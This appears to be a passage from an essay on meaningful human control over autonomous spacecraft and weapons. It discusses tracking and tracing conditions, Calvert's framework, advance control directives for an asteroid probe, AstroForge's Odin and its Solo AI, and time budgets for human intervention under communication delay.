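Suppose a Mars rover has to reach a rocky outcrop. The short route crosses 50 metres of loose sand and takes an afternoon, while the long route runs over firm ground and takes three days. The rover chooses its own route, and nobody can contact it until it is well on its way.

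The engineer on Earth who drives the rover doesn't want its wheels to sink. The mission's scientist wants to study the outcrop. The space agency wants the rover to last two more years, and it bars rovers from certain areas so that they don't carry microbes from Earth there. Together, these reasons favour the long route. To test tracking, an engineer can change one thing at a time.

| Reason | Near or distant | The one change | What a rover that tracks this reason does |
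|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: don't sink | Near | The sand is firm | Takes the short route |
| Scientist: study the outcrop | In between | She chooses a rock on the near side of the sand | Takes neither route |
| Agency: make the rover last | Distant | The mission is about to end, so the agency accepts more risk | Takes the short route |
| Agency: protect certain areas | Distant | The long route enters a protected area | Avoids the long route, and waits if the sand is too risky |

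A single correct choice proves little, because a rover can make it for the wrong reason. If the firm ground happened to be darker than the sand, a rover whose software steered it toward dark ground would also take the long route. The test in the first row would reveal this, because the rover would still avoid pale sand that was firm enough to drive on.

The rover can detect sand for itself, but someone has to tell it when a scientist changes her mind. The system that must track her reasons therefore includes the flight team and the radio link. If she chooses a new rock on Monday and the next contact window is on Tuesday, the system fails to respond to her new reason for a day. Messages have to arrive about as quickly as people's reasons change, but people don't need to be in contact throughout the drive.

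To test for tracing, an investigator would look for one person who understands the rover's route software and knows that others will hold them responsible for the routes it chooses. The programmer knows that the software mistakes crusted sand for rock when the sun is low, but assumes that the driver decides when it is safe to use. The driver knows that everyone will blame her if the rover gets stuck, but believes the software can recognise sand. The manager who approved the software read a one-page summary. All three are competent and well-meaning, but none satisfies tracing.

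Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find it between carmakers and drivers. The rover team could close the gap by giving the driver the test results and training her to use them. If she already had the results but never opened the file, she was arguably "in a position to understand", so the tracing condition might be met and she would have much less of an excuse.

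### Calvert's framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to turn the account into a procedure that engineers can follow. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles:

- Distinguish people and systems close to the operation from those further away.
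- Satisfy tracing.
- Satisfy tracking, and let people challenge what the system does.
- Consider the whole system, including how its parts interact.
- Apply the requirement when designing a system and again when evaluating it.
- Keep improving the system, both through deliberate changes from outside and through experience.
- Involve a broad range of stakeholders.
- Make clear who does what when people and machines share control.
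- Build in redundancy, which Calvert notes was not previously part of the theory.

The framework itself is a map with three levels. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Around them are the designers and manufacturers, those who train the user, and the environment in which the machine operates. Government, regulators and society are on the outside. An engineer completes the map in five steps:

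1. List the subsystems and mark each as near or distant.
2. Find every person or machine that can control the operation directly, and assess how well they can do so and how they could improve.
3. Find those who can influence the machine from further away, through its design, evaluation or regulation, and ask how they could have it changed.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the machine, check what they know and can do, and add training, certification or backups where needed.
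5. Work out how the machine will respond to people's reasons, and how designers will keep checking that it does.

For the rover, step 4 should reveal that the programmer knows something the driver doesn't. Calvert proposes three further steps for adapting the map to a particular field. First, engineers identify the field's constraints and fit the principles to them. Next, they decide where people must step in and how to limit the risks. Finally, they test the result with regulators, practitioners and others affected. In Calvert's medical example, a physician must approve a computer's diagnosis before treatment, and the software alerts staff when a diagnosis is uncertain. Similarly, a rover could stop and wait for instructions whenever both of its routes looked too dangerous.

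The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the framework. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, and leaves engineers to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The framework gives the least help with step 5, which needs it most and includes the rover test in the table.

### Whose reasons count

Suppose the scientist learns that frost on the outcrop will be gone by tomorrow. She now has a strong reason to send the rover across the sand, and the driver still has a strong reason not to. The rover can't satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers must decide case by case whose reasons are relevant. They accept that people may agree on the tracking condition but disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

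Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that such a vague idea of relevance would lead to arbitrary design choices, and they offered their scale partly to help designers set priorities. But how near a reason is doesn't determine how much it should count. The mission's purpose usually matters more than a single manoeuvre, but the rover should stop for a cliff in front of it whatever the purpose.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system should track normative reasons, which really do count for or against an action, and that tracking the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. If the scientist wants the frost mainly to beat a rival to publication, that explains her request but may not justify risking the rover. The paper also argues that if tracking is supposed to help decide who is responsible, the account has to treat reasons as belonging to particular people. This conflicts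 with moral theories that hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone, including many versions of consequentialism, so engineers who adopt the requirement are taking a side in moral philosophy, even if it looks neutral to them.

Supporters can reply that space agencies had these conflicts long before rovers chose their own routes. Flight teams already argue about a sequence before they send it. To design for tracking, they have to settle some of those arguments earlier and record the decisions, which at least lets others see whose reasons prevailed.

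### Measuring responsiveness

Even if everyone agrees which reasons count, an engineer still has to show that the rover responds to them. Suppose there are ten relevant reasons and each is simply present or absent. Changing them one at a time takes 11 tests, including the starting case, but testing every combination takes 1,024. A rover might respond correctly to a deadline and to loose sand separately, but make a terrible choice when it faces both. The real number of combinations is even larger, because conditions such as sand vary in more than two ways.

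Another problem is deciding how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness on a "sufficient number of occasions", and say that the right level depends on the setting. A care robot, for instance, should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot should. Varying the level by setting is sensible, but a test engineer still wouldn't know whether 95 correct routes out of 100 are enough.

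Calvert reports that research on measurement is still under way. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and colleagues proposed a model that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The model measures tracing, though, so a high score would not show that the vehicle responds to the right reasons. For now, engineers can use tests like the rover's to find failures of tracking, but not to prove that there are none.

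### Understanding a learned controller

The tracing condition may be hard to satisfy if the rover's route software is a learned controller, because even its programmers may be unable to explain why it prefers one route. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say their account applies equally to machine learning. They require someone to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, which is different from being able to explain every calculation. An engineer who has tested the controller on hundreds of slopes may know well where it fails.

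However, the engineer may be wrong. The people who trained the wolf classifier could have tested it on thousands more photographs with the same snowy backgrounds and become more confident in it. If no test on Earth uses sand like a certain kind found on Mars, perhaps nobody can understand how the controller will behave there.

There may also be too much for one person to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six things a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and the training of the staff who monitor it. A flight director faces a comparable list. Project managers can divide the work among specialists, but the account still requires at least one person who understands both the system and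 their own responsibility for it.

Calvert counts learning after launch as a possible improvement, because a machine that learns may come to respond better to people's reasons. But each change also makes the team's knowledge of the machine a little more out of date. Unless the team kept testing it, a rover that learned on Mars might respond better to people's reasons every month while fewer and fewer people understood it.

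### Wood's criticism

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after deployment. Wood mainly argues against the demand by Article 36 and Human Rights Watch for human control over each attack. Wood calls this demand a "ban in disguise" because it would prohibit any weapon that works without live supervision, including anti-missile systems. It could also prohibit older weapons that scatter several warheads, if each warhead's strike counted as a separate attack.

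Wood proposes that people exercise control by setting limits beforehand. For example, users of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers can keep it away from farms and building sites, deploy it at night, shut it down after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and holds that being in the policy loop is enough for meaningful control.

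Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept much of this, and Wood says their work gives the idea a solid philosophical grounding. But Wood rejects their tracking condition. A smart thermostat, for example, might learn to keep an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although a colleague is coming to visit who could get ill from the cold. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason for keeping the room warm, but in Wood's view it is still under the control of the owner, who has simply been forgetful. Similarly, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, but uses it with gross negligence.

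Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to moral reasons, because machines carry out processes rather than make decisions. Wood asks instead whether a machine extends its user's will, which depends on the user knowing it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood contrasts this with software that recommends targets to people who defer to it, and who may have very little control even if they approve every strike.

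Wood acknowledges limits to this argument. It assumes that people are acting in good faith, excludes machines that learn in the field, and isn't meant as a case for using autonomous weapons.

Defenders of tracking can reply that the system includes people as well as the machine. If a commander keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farms, the commander and the weapon together respond to the reason for sparing farmers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving separate lanes to self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. On this reading, many of Wood's limits are ways of achieving tracking.

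The thermostat case is a real disagreement, because neither the machine nor its owner responded to the colleague's illness. Wood is right that the owner can be blamed. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted meaningful human control to prevent unreasonable risks as well as to preserve responsibility, and the thermostat case shows that a system can preserve responsibility without preventing those risks. If a rover's driver forgets to mark a patch of sand and the rover drives into it, Wood would say that the driver was in control and used that control carelessly. That may be enough to decide who was at fault, but the engineers would still need to know that neither the rover nor its team had any way to notice the sand, or it could happen again on the next drive.

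## The view that control is exercised before launch

On the third view of meaningful human control, people control a spacecraft through a long series of decisions about what to build, what to test and what to allow, and they have made most of them by the time it flies alone. Their mistakes also typically come before the machine acts, as when a rover's driver forgets to mark a patch of sand before the rover moves. A controller watching a screen may add to the control these decisions give but cannot replace it.

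### A series of judgements

This view also comes from the debate about weapons. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises a three-part series in *International Law Studies*. It treats human control as judgements made by different people throughout a system's lifecycle, and each part of the series covers one group. Software developers choose the training data, the software's structure and what appears on the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and can confine it to a certain area, period or type of target. Operators guide and watch the weapon, and stop it if something goes wrong.

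Public debate concentrates on the operators, but according to Just Security they have in some ways the least control of the three groups. They are prone to automation bias and fatigue, and their screens may not show how uncertain the machine's output is. Developers can do more good or harm. If they train a weapon on unrepresentative data, it may systematically misidentify targets, no matter who supervises it. States must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (after which the campaign group is named), and they cannot do so without examining the design. Just Security therefore argues that lawyers should be on a project from the start, because otherwise programmers end up settling legal questions as if they were technical ones.

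Lena Trabucco, who studies AI and international law, makes a similar case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She imagines a drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests its operator's permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with one second left, so the drone strikes anyway and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks an inquiry that considered only whether the operator had control would miss the people who designed the drone and the planner who sent it there with permission to strike in remote areas. Even the operator's judgement depends partly on the designers, because an operator who sees a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy may decide differently from one who sees a 5 per cent chance that it isn't.

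Trabucco also criticises Article 36's original conditions for control. She argues that the law of war already requires commanders to have adequate information, and that requiring a human action for each attack gives up the main advantage of autonomy. She adds that accountability matters only after an attack, so it has no effect on what the weapon does. This last point is the least convincing, because an engineer who knows that investigators may ask why she approved a valve has a reason to test it again. If people exercise most of their control before launch, the prospect of being held accountable is also most useful then.

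*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by a NATO research group. They think that where jamming, speed or sheer numbers rule out live supervision, prior or indirect control may be the only feasible kind. This is difficult because people have to work out the moral and legal complications in advance. They also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's suggestion that control over design is stricter than control during use, since an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it does.

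Proponents of this view mostly argue that decisions made early in the lifecycle are part of human control, which few people would dispute. They give only limited support to the stronger claim that such decisions can be enough on their own. Just Security calls operators essential despite their limits, and Trabucco states that she is not claiming that all the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

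### Early freedom and late knowledge

One common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is too ambiguous to use in law or policy. Boardman and McNeish attribute this complaint to the scholar J. Kwik and to several governments. A NATO team responded by dividing human control into six dimensions, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
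- the means to change the system's behaviour, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand
- enough time to decide and act
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the state the system is in
- the ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it

While designing a spacecraft, engineers have plenty of time and can change almost anything, but they know little about the situation it will meet. After it arrives, the flight team knows much more but can change much less. For example, a team that discovers an asteroid is spinning twice as fast as expected cannot fit a better thruster. Those who favour control before launch assume that the early freedom is worth more than the later knowledge. This assumption is reasonable for a satellite that repeats a well-understood job, but poor for the first visit to an unknown object.

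The NATO group also drafted sample requirements from the six dimensions, with blanks for each project to fill in. One that suits spacecraft particularly well requires a system to give trained people the information they need for a "sufficiently accurate" understanding of the future situation in which it will act without supervision. Each project must define "sufficiently accurate" for itself. A space agency might require the flight director to correctly predict the craft's response in 18 out of 20 unfamiliar simulator situations before it goes out of contact. The figure is arbitrary, but it gives the agency a test that the word "meaningful" doesn't provide.

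### What can still change after launch

Suppose a space agency is building a probe to orbit and map a small asteroid. During the mission, the Sun will come between the probe and Earth and block the radio link for two weeks. The table gives one decision from each stage of the probe's lifecycle, with design split into hardware and software.

| Stage | A decision | Who takes it | What records it | Can it change after launch? |
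|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The probe must stay at least 3 km from the surface | The agency and its designers | Requirements document | Yes, but the probe obeys the old figure until someone sends a new one |
| Design (hardware) | The battery lasts three hours without sunlight | Electrical engineers | Drawings and parts list | No |
| Design (software) | The probe retreats if it is unsure of its position | Programmers | Flight code | Yes, over the uplink |
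| Test | A camera that fails once in 200 trials is good enough | Test engineers and the project manager | Test report and signed exception | No, though software may work around the camera |
| Launch approval | The remaining risk is acceptable | The approving official; regulators | Signed approval; licences | No, once the rocket has left |
| Operation | The probe maps the north before the south | Scientists and flight controllers | Command sequence | Yes, until contact ends |
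| Software updates | The probe may now choose its own height | Programmers, testers and the flight director | New code and its test results | Yes, unless the update disables the radio |
| Disposal | The probe leaves orbit when propellant runs low | The agency and regulators | Disposal plan and an onboard trigger | Yes, while propellant and the uplink last |

Two of these records can disagree without anyone noticing. If the agency raises the minimum distance from 3 to 4 kilometres in its requirements document and nobody changes the code, people on Earth will believe the limit is 4 kilometres while the probe still uses 3. A manager who wants to know what people have really decided for the probe therefore has to check the code as well as the paperwork.

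Every "yes" in the last column depends on the uplink. During the two weeks when the spacecraft is behind the Sun, they all become "no", and the agency cannot change the decisions it has already made.

### Advance control directives

For such periods, people can write down their decisions beforehand in an advance control directive, which Boardman and McNeish mention as one form of prior control. The name echoes the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak for themselves. Boardman and McNeish give no template, but the controls they list elsewhere suggest that a directive could contain limits on time, place and behaviour, fixed responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting or disabling the system.

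A short directive for the asteroid probe might read as follows:

1. This directive takes effect at the last contact before the Sun blocks the link. It ends when the probe receives a valid command, or after 20 days if none arrives. In the second case the probe stops mapping, retreats to 50 km and calls Earth every hour.
2. The probe's task is to map the northern half of the asteroid. Its survival matters more than the map.
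3. The probe may choose what to photograph. It may fire its thrusters to stay between 5 and 20 km from the surface, but must not change its speed by more than 2 metres a second in total.
4. The probe must not go within 3 km of the surface, release its lander, or alter its own software or any limit in this directive.
5. The probe must stop mapping and retreat to 50 km if it detects loose rock nearby, if its two estimates of its position differ by more than 500 metres, or if it has less than 4 kg of propellant.
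6. In any situation that this directive does not cover, the probe must also stop mapping and retreat to 50 km.
7. The probe must store each decision with the readings behind it, and send these first when contact returns.
8. Signatures: the head of navigation, for the figures in clauses 3 to 5; the head of software, for the claim that the attached code carries out clauses 1 and 3 to 7; and the flight director, who has read the list of known faults and has the authority to refuse.

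The flight director is the spacecraft's nearest equivalent to a commander. She doesn't need to know how to write the code. Just Security notes that nobody expects commanders to know the physics of bullets, but they do need to understand a weapon's risks thoroughly. The other two signatories vouch for matters she can't check herself, so that investigators can later tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one.

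The directive controls the probe only because programmers turn its clauses into code, such as a timer that counts 20 days or a check that blocks a thruster firing. Testers can simulate each case for these clauses and see whether the probe does what the directive requires. No single line of code can implement clause 2, which ranks survival above a map. That clause binds the people who choose the figures in the other clauses and gives investigators a standard for judging them. The directive should also require the flight director to sign again if anyone changes the code after she has signed.

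Testers might also notice that clauses 3 and 5 of the draft can conflict. Suppose the probe has used 1.9 of its allowed 2 metres a second when it detects loose rock. Clause 5 requires it to retreat, but clause 3 seems to forbid it from firing its thrusters for long enough to get away. The team can fix this by reserving some of the allowance for a retreat, if somebody notices the conflict before contact ends.

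Doctors face conflicts like this too, but a doctor can interpret an advance care directive in light of what the patient probably wanted, or ask the family. The probe cannot consult anyone, and it will carry out a badly worded clause exactly as written. In 2005, for instance, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach autonomously. A patient's directive also mainly affects the patient, whereas an operator who signs one for a satellite in a crowded orbit puts other people's satellites at risk.

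### AstroForge and the loss of Odin

The asteroid probe loses contact for two weeks, but AstroForge, an American start-up founded in 2022 that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly a mission with no commands at all. The company says that Autonomy-1, due to fly in 2027, will be the first mission to run from its separation from the rocket to its end "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Sputnik 1 arguably did this in 1957, though it only had to transmit a simple radio signal.

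AstroForge's previous spacecraft, Odin, shows how much can go wrong with a radio link. The company built it in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and launched it on 26 February 2025 to look at an asteroid that might be rich in platinum-group metals. *Odin't*, the company's debrief by Snowden, describes the attempts to reach it. The main ground station, in Australia, had technical problems during the first hours, when Odin was closest and contact should have been easiest. About seven hours after launch, an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish picked up a faint signal, and a second signal followed eight hours later. The team kept sending commands for more than 18 hours a day but never established lasting contact.

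Nearly every ground station had a fault. One was transmitting with the wrong polarisation and another had the wrong coordinates. A third had lost an amplifier the day before launch, and a new mobile-phone mast was interfering with a fourth. Several had joined the network only weeks earlier, which left little time for tests. Other missions wanted the same large dishes. According to AstroForge's *Earning the Learnings*, the stations' beams were about 0.3 degrees wide. At 100,000 kilometres, such a beam covers a circle only about 520 kilometres across, so an operator who is slightly wrong about a craft's position will miss it.

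However, Odin may have failed because of its solar panels rather than the ground stations. Snowden reports that the company's leading theory is that the panels did not extend fully. Tests had revealed a possible problem with them before the spacecraft shipped, and without them the battery would last only about two and a half hours. The team also knew that Odin's power amplifier, which it needed to transmit, did not switch on by default. The team launched Odin anyway, after estimating a 30 per cent chance of success.

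This supports the view that the important decisions come before launch. AstroForge's own lessons are mostly about earlier stages: making the craft transmit automatically when it starts up, testing it exactly as it will fly, and checking each ground station independently. But Odin is also evidence for keeping an uplink. Snowden reports that the team at one point commanded Odin to switch on its amplifier and briefly achieved two-way communication. The uplink let a person on Earth correct a poor choice made before launch.

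### Solo and a mission without commands

AstroForge's main reasons for autonomy are practical. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* quotes the company as saying that communications with deep space are limited, ground stations are expensive, and every mission needs a specialised team, which becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic reports that about a hundred people worked in eight-hour shifts to operate OSIRIS-REx, the NASA probe that reached the asteroid Bennu in 2018. Signal delay is a lesser problem at the distances AstroForge plans for. According to the company, the radio on its next spacecraft works up to 20 million kilometres away, where a signal takes about 67 seconds to arrive. With funding for staff and antennas, controllers could still make many decisions despite a round-trip delay of just over two minutes.

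AstroForge's software has two layers. The lower one is conventional flight software, which uses models of physics and is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The upper one is Solo, an AI model that the company developed itself. Clubic reports that Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next. In principle, engineers can program the lower layer to reject dangerous instructions from Solo, but they have to choose which instructions to reject. Onboard monitors can do a similar job, and the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, has already flown some alongside a neural network that was controlling a satellite.

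AstroForge plans to test Solo first in shadow mode, in which it will use live data to recommend decisions while engineers on Earth make the real ones. It will fly on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft bound for a metallic asteroid. ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* reports that the company announced on 4 June 2026 that it had finished assembly and would move on to environmental tests. The company will choose the target asteroid very late because the choice depends on the launch date. Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reports a planned launch before the end of the year, on the Falcon 9 rocket that will also carry a lunar lander. As of late September 2026, DeepSpace-2 had not launched, so Solo had not yet been tested in shadow mode.

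A good result from that trial would be useful but limited. If Solo and the engineers disagree on the third day, the spacecraft will follow the engineers. Solo will then be judging situations that the engineers' choices created, so nobody will see where a month of its own decisions would have led. A smooth flight would also include few of the emergencies for which AstroForge most needs evidence, although the team could simulate some on the ground.

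Autonomy-1 will then fly on the first launch of Nova, a rocket built by Stoke Space. According to Clubic, the spacecraft will operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun, and will send data to Earth without receiving any instructions. The team could still intervene in an emergency if the spacecraft has a command receiver that they have merely promised not to use, but without a receiver they could only watch a fault develop, possibly for days.

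There are good arguments for the more extreme design. A spacecraft that cannot receive commands is safe from controllers who send the wrong file and intruders who send a hostile one. Its engineers may also be more thorough, because they can't put off difficult decisions until the flight. If the spacecraft flies far from anyone else's, a failure mostly hurts the people who chose to take part. These arguments are much weaker in a busy Earth orbit, where another satellite's owner might need to ask the operators to move it.

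But the design also means that no one can correct a mistake after launch. If Odin had been unable to receive commands, its amplifier would have stayed off unless someone had programmed it to switch on by itself. AstroForge can now prevent that particular mistake, but a mission without commands also needs protection from mistakes that nobody has made yet. The company has so far sent only one spacecraft into deep space, and it lost that one within two days.

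### When hundreds of people share control

If hundreds of people each exercise a little control, there may be no one who answers for the result. Trabucco calls this the "many hands problem". She thinks it also has a useful side, because each extra person is another chance to build in good judgement. This is true, but each is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose 200 people each make one decision that could end a mission, and each gets it right 999 times out of 1,000. At least one of the decisions will be wrong in about 18 per cent of missions.

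Odin's ground stations are a real example on a smaller scale. Different stations had the wrong polarisation, the wrong coordinates, a lost amplifier and interference, and none of these alone explains the spacecraft's silence. An investigator would find several small failures and perhaps nobody whose share was large enough to blame for the loss.

Before the launch, AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, wrote in *Mission 2 Preview*, "If this mission fails, the fault lies with me alone," explaining that he had asked his team to work at exceptional speed and take exceptional risks. His claim is reasonable for the solar panels, because the company knew about the possible problem and he could have waited. It is less convincing for the interference from the mobile-phone mast, which the company did not expect. He can accept the blame for that, but doing so doesn't mean he had control over it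 before launch.

Defenders of control before launch can reply that shared responsibility need not be vague. Just Security calls for states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when, and Boardman and McNeish list recording who is responsible for a system's effects as an example of oversight. The asteroid probe's directive makes the head of navigation responsible for the distances, the head of software for the code, and the flight director for the decision to let the probe go out of contact in that condition. AstroForge's plan to verify every ground station itself similarly assigns responsibility for a problem that neither of two organisations clearly had to handle before. The flight director's role also comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, provided that she understands what she is signing.

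The flight director may not understand what she is signing. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person who has little power over the system, mainly to satisfy its policy or to have someone to blame. They have operators in mind, but a signatory can be in the same position. If the flight director receives a 400-page file the evening before launch, and everyone knows that the company would lose its place on the rocket if she refused to sign, her signature gives her very little control.

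An auditor can apply the NATO team's six dimensions to the flight director as well as to the spacecraft, checking whether she was free to refuse to sign, had time to read the file, and could have predicted what the probe would do if it met loose rock. An organisation in which nobody has ever refused to sign should be concerned about what the auditor would find.

This reply covers what people knew, or should have known, when they signed, but not what they learn later. An engineer who finds a dangerous error in the code a week after launch needs an uplink to correct it, however careful she was beforehand. Leaving out the command receiver removes everyone's chance to change their mind, so someone should sign for that decision separately. For a cheap test flight far from other spacecraft, that person would probably have a good defence.

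## How much delay still leaves a person time to decide

If a person must be able to step in while the outcome can still change, engineers need to know how long stepping in takes. They can estimate this for a given event by adding up the time each step takes, from when the spacecraft detects a problem to when it carries out a command from Earth. Distance lengthens only two of those steps, the signal's trip to Earth and the command's trip back, and near Earth it adds almost nothing to the total.

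### The time budget

Live control is possible only if

*D* + *W* + 2*L* + *H* + *E* < *T*

where

- *D* is the time the spacecraft takes to detect the event
- *W* is the wait for a contact window
- *L* is the light time, which counts twice because the news has to come down and the command has to go up
- *H* is the time people take to understand the news and decide
- *E* is the time the spacecraft takes to carry out the command
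- *T* is the time until it is too late to change the outcome.

People therefore have at most *T* − *D* − *W* − 2*L* − *E* to make a decision. If that figure is negative, nobody can step in, however fast they think. If it is positive but very small, the controller has an abort button but too little time to decide whether to use it.

*W* also counts twice if a contact window closes while the controllers are still discussing the problem, because their command then has to wait for the next one. People can gain time by predicting an event. Two satellites may pass each other in a fraction of a second, but if navigators foresee the collision three days ahead, *T* is three days.

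*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a paper on planning software for robots on the Moon, includes a time budget for asking a flight controller's permission. It allows 1.27 seconds each way for light to travel, 3 seconds each way for relays and ground computers, and 300 seconds for the controller to review the request. The total is 308.5 seconds, of which light travel is less than 1 per cent. The 300 seconds are an assumption, but even a controller who answered in ten seconds would take longer than the 8.5 seconds of signal and relay delay.

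The robot must also send its request early enough to receive an answer before it loses sight of Earth. In fifteen of the paper's missions, Earth stays in view for 925 seconds, so the robot must send the request within the first 616.5 seconds. Earth then drops below the horizon at the chosen site and, on the October 2028 date the paper uses, stays there for 13.4 days. A robot that sent its request a minute too late would have to wait nearly two weeks for permission, even though a radio signal takes less than a second and a half to travel between Earth and the Moon.

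### Light times

| Where the spacecraft is | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, 500 km up | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.02 s |
| Geostationary orbit | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |
| The Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 min | 6 min |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 min | 44 min |
| Jupiter | 35 to 52 min | 1 h 10 min to 1 h 43 min |
| Voyager 1, on 18 November 2026 | 24 h | 48 h |

NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the one-way figures for the Moon, Mars and Voyager 1. The figures for the two Earth orbits are calculated from the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Those for Jupiter are calculated from the 8 minutes 20 seconds that sunlight takes to reach Earth and Jupiter's distance from the Sun, which is about 5.2 times Earth's.

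Real links are slower than this. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a 2024 review by NASA researchers Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, puts the expected round-trip delay for the Artemis missions to the Moon at 4 to 14 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds during Apollo. The Moon is about as far away now as it was then, so the extra delay must come from the equipment.

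### Three worked cases

The next table applies the budget to a satellite under threat, a satellite with a failing battery and a spacecraft landing on Mars. All the figures except the light times and contact windows are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| | Threat in geostationary orbit | Power fault in low orbit | Landing on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 s | 1 min | 5 s |
| Wait for contact | None | 4 h 38 min | None |
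| Signals, both ways | 0.24 s | Under 0.02 s | 22 min |
| Human decision | 8 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Execution | 2 min 21 s | 1 min | 5 s |
| **Total** | **10 min 41 s** | **4 h 45 min** | **23 min 10 s** |
| **Time the event allows** | **10 min** | **3 h** | **7 min** |

All three commands arrive too late, each for a different reason.

The first case adapts a scenario from The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*. An American early-warning satellite detects another craft closing in and has "mere seconds" to respond. Seeing the threat on a screen, analysing it and getting approval through the chain of command take up nearly all the time needed for a human decision. The essay mentions these steps but says a "massive light-time delay" makes a human decision impossible, although light makes the round trip to geostationary orbit in about a quarter of a second.

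In the table, the other craft is 30 kilometres away and approaching at 50 metres a second, which gives the satellite ten minutes. The controller takes one minute to decide and the chain of command takes seven. The command would be 41 seconds late, and would still be late if radio signals were instantaneous. If the commander had given the controller permission beforehand to dodge such objects, the total time would fall to 3 minutes 41 seconds, leaving more than six minutes to spare.

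The manoeuvre itself also takes time. A satellite that can accelerate at one centimetre per second squared needs 141 seconds to move 100 metres out of the way. With only five seconds, it would move about 12 centimetres, so even automatic control wouldn't save it. On these figures, a fully automatic satellite needs 161 seconds of warning and one with a trusted controller needs 221, so automation helps it to dodge only when the warning time falls between the two. Automation matters much more for defences that work almost instantly, such as closing a shutter to protect a sensor from a laser. It also matters if an enemy jams the link, because the wait for contact then has no known end. But the time a signal takes to travel at the speed of light is not enough to show that armed forces must let satellites defend themselves.

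In the second case, a satellite in low orbit loses power from its solar panels just as it goes out of contact, and its battery lasts three hours. Like the small satellite STF-1, it has five ten-minute passes a day over its ground station. If the passes were evenly spaced, the next one would begin 4 hours 38 minutes later, more than an hour and a half after the battery ran out. Controllers would be too late even if they decided instantly, and light time would make no difference. Real passes often come in clusters, which makes the longest gap longer.

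The operator can shorten the delay by paying for a relay satellite link. Even a slow link of 9.6 kilobits (1,200 bytes) a second is plenty for an alarm and a short reply. With a relay always in view, the total would fall to about seven minutes. It is cheaper to increase *T*. In safe mode, with any working panels turned towards the Sun, the satellite may be able to wait for days.

Neither solution works for the third case, a Mars landing, because the lander can't pause its descent and extra staff and antennas can't shorten the signal's travel time. A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. If Mars is 11 light-minutes away, the signal that the descent has begun reaches Earth four minutes after the spacecraft has landed or crashed. Even an instant reply would reach Mars 15 minutes after the descent ended.

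When Mars is at its nearest, the first signal from a lander's seven-minute descent reaches Earth after three minutes, and an instant reply would arrive with one minute of the descent left. But the person who sent it would have seen only the first moments of the descent and had no time to think about them. Live control of a seven-minute event needs a one-way light time well under three and a half minutes, and Mars almost never comes that close.

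Near Earth, an operator who says that there was no time to ask anyone should be able to show which step used it up.

### Steering through a delay

Some tasks, such as picking up a rock or plugging in a cable, need a series of small decisions, each with its own time budget. In an early experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how long people took to do a simple task with a remotely controlled arm under a transmission delay. In some circumstances, they could predict this time from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

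In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), most operators spontaneously adopted what Ferrell called a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made one movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next.

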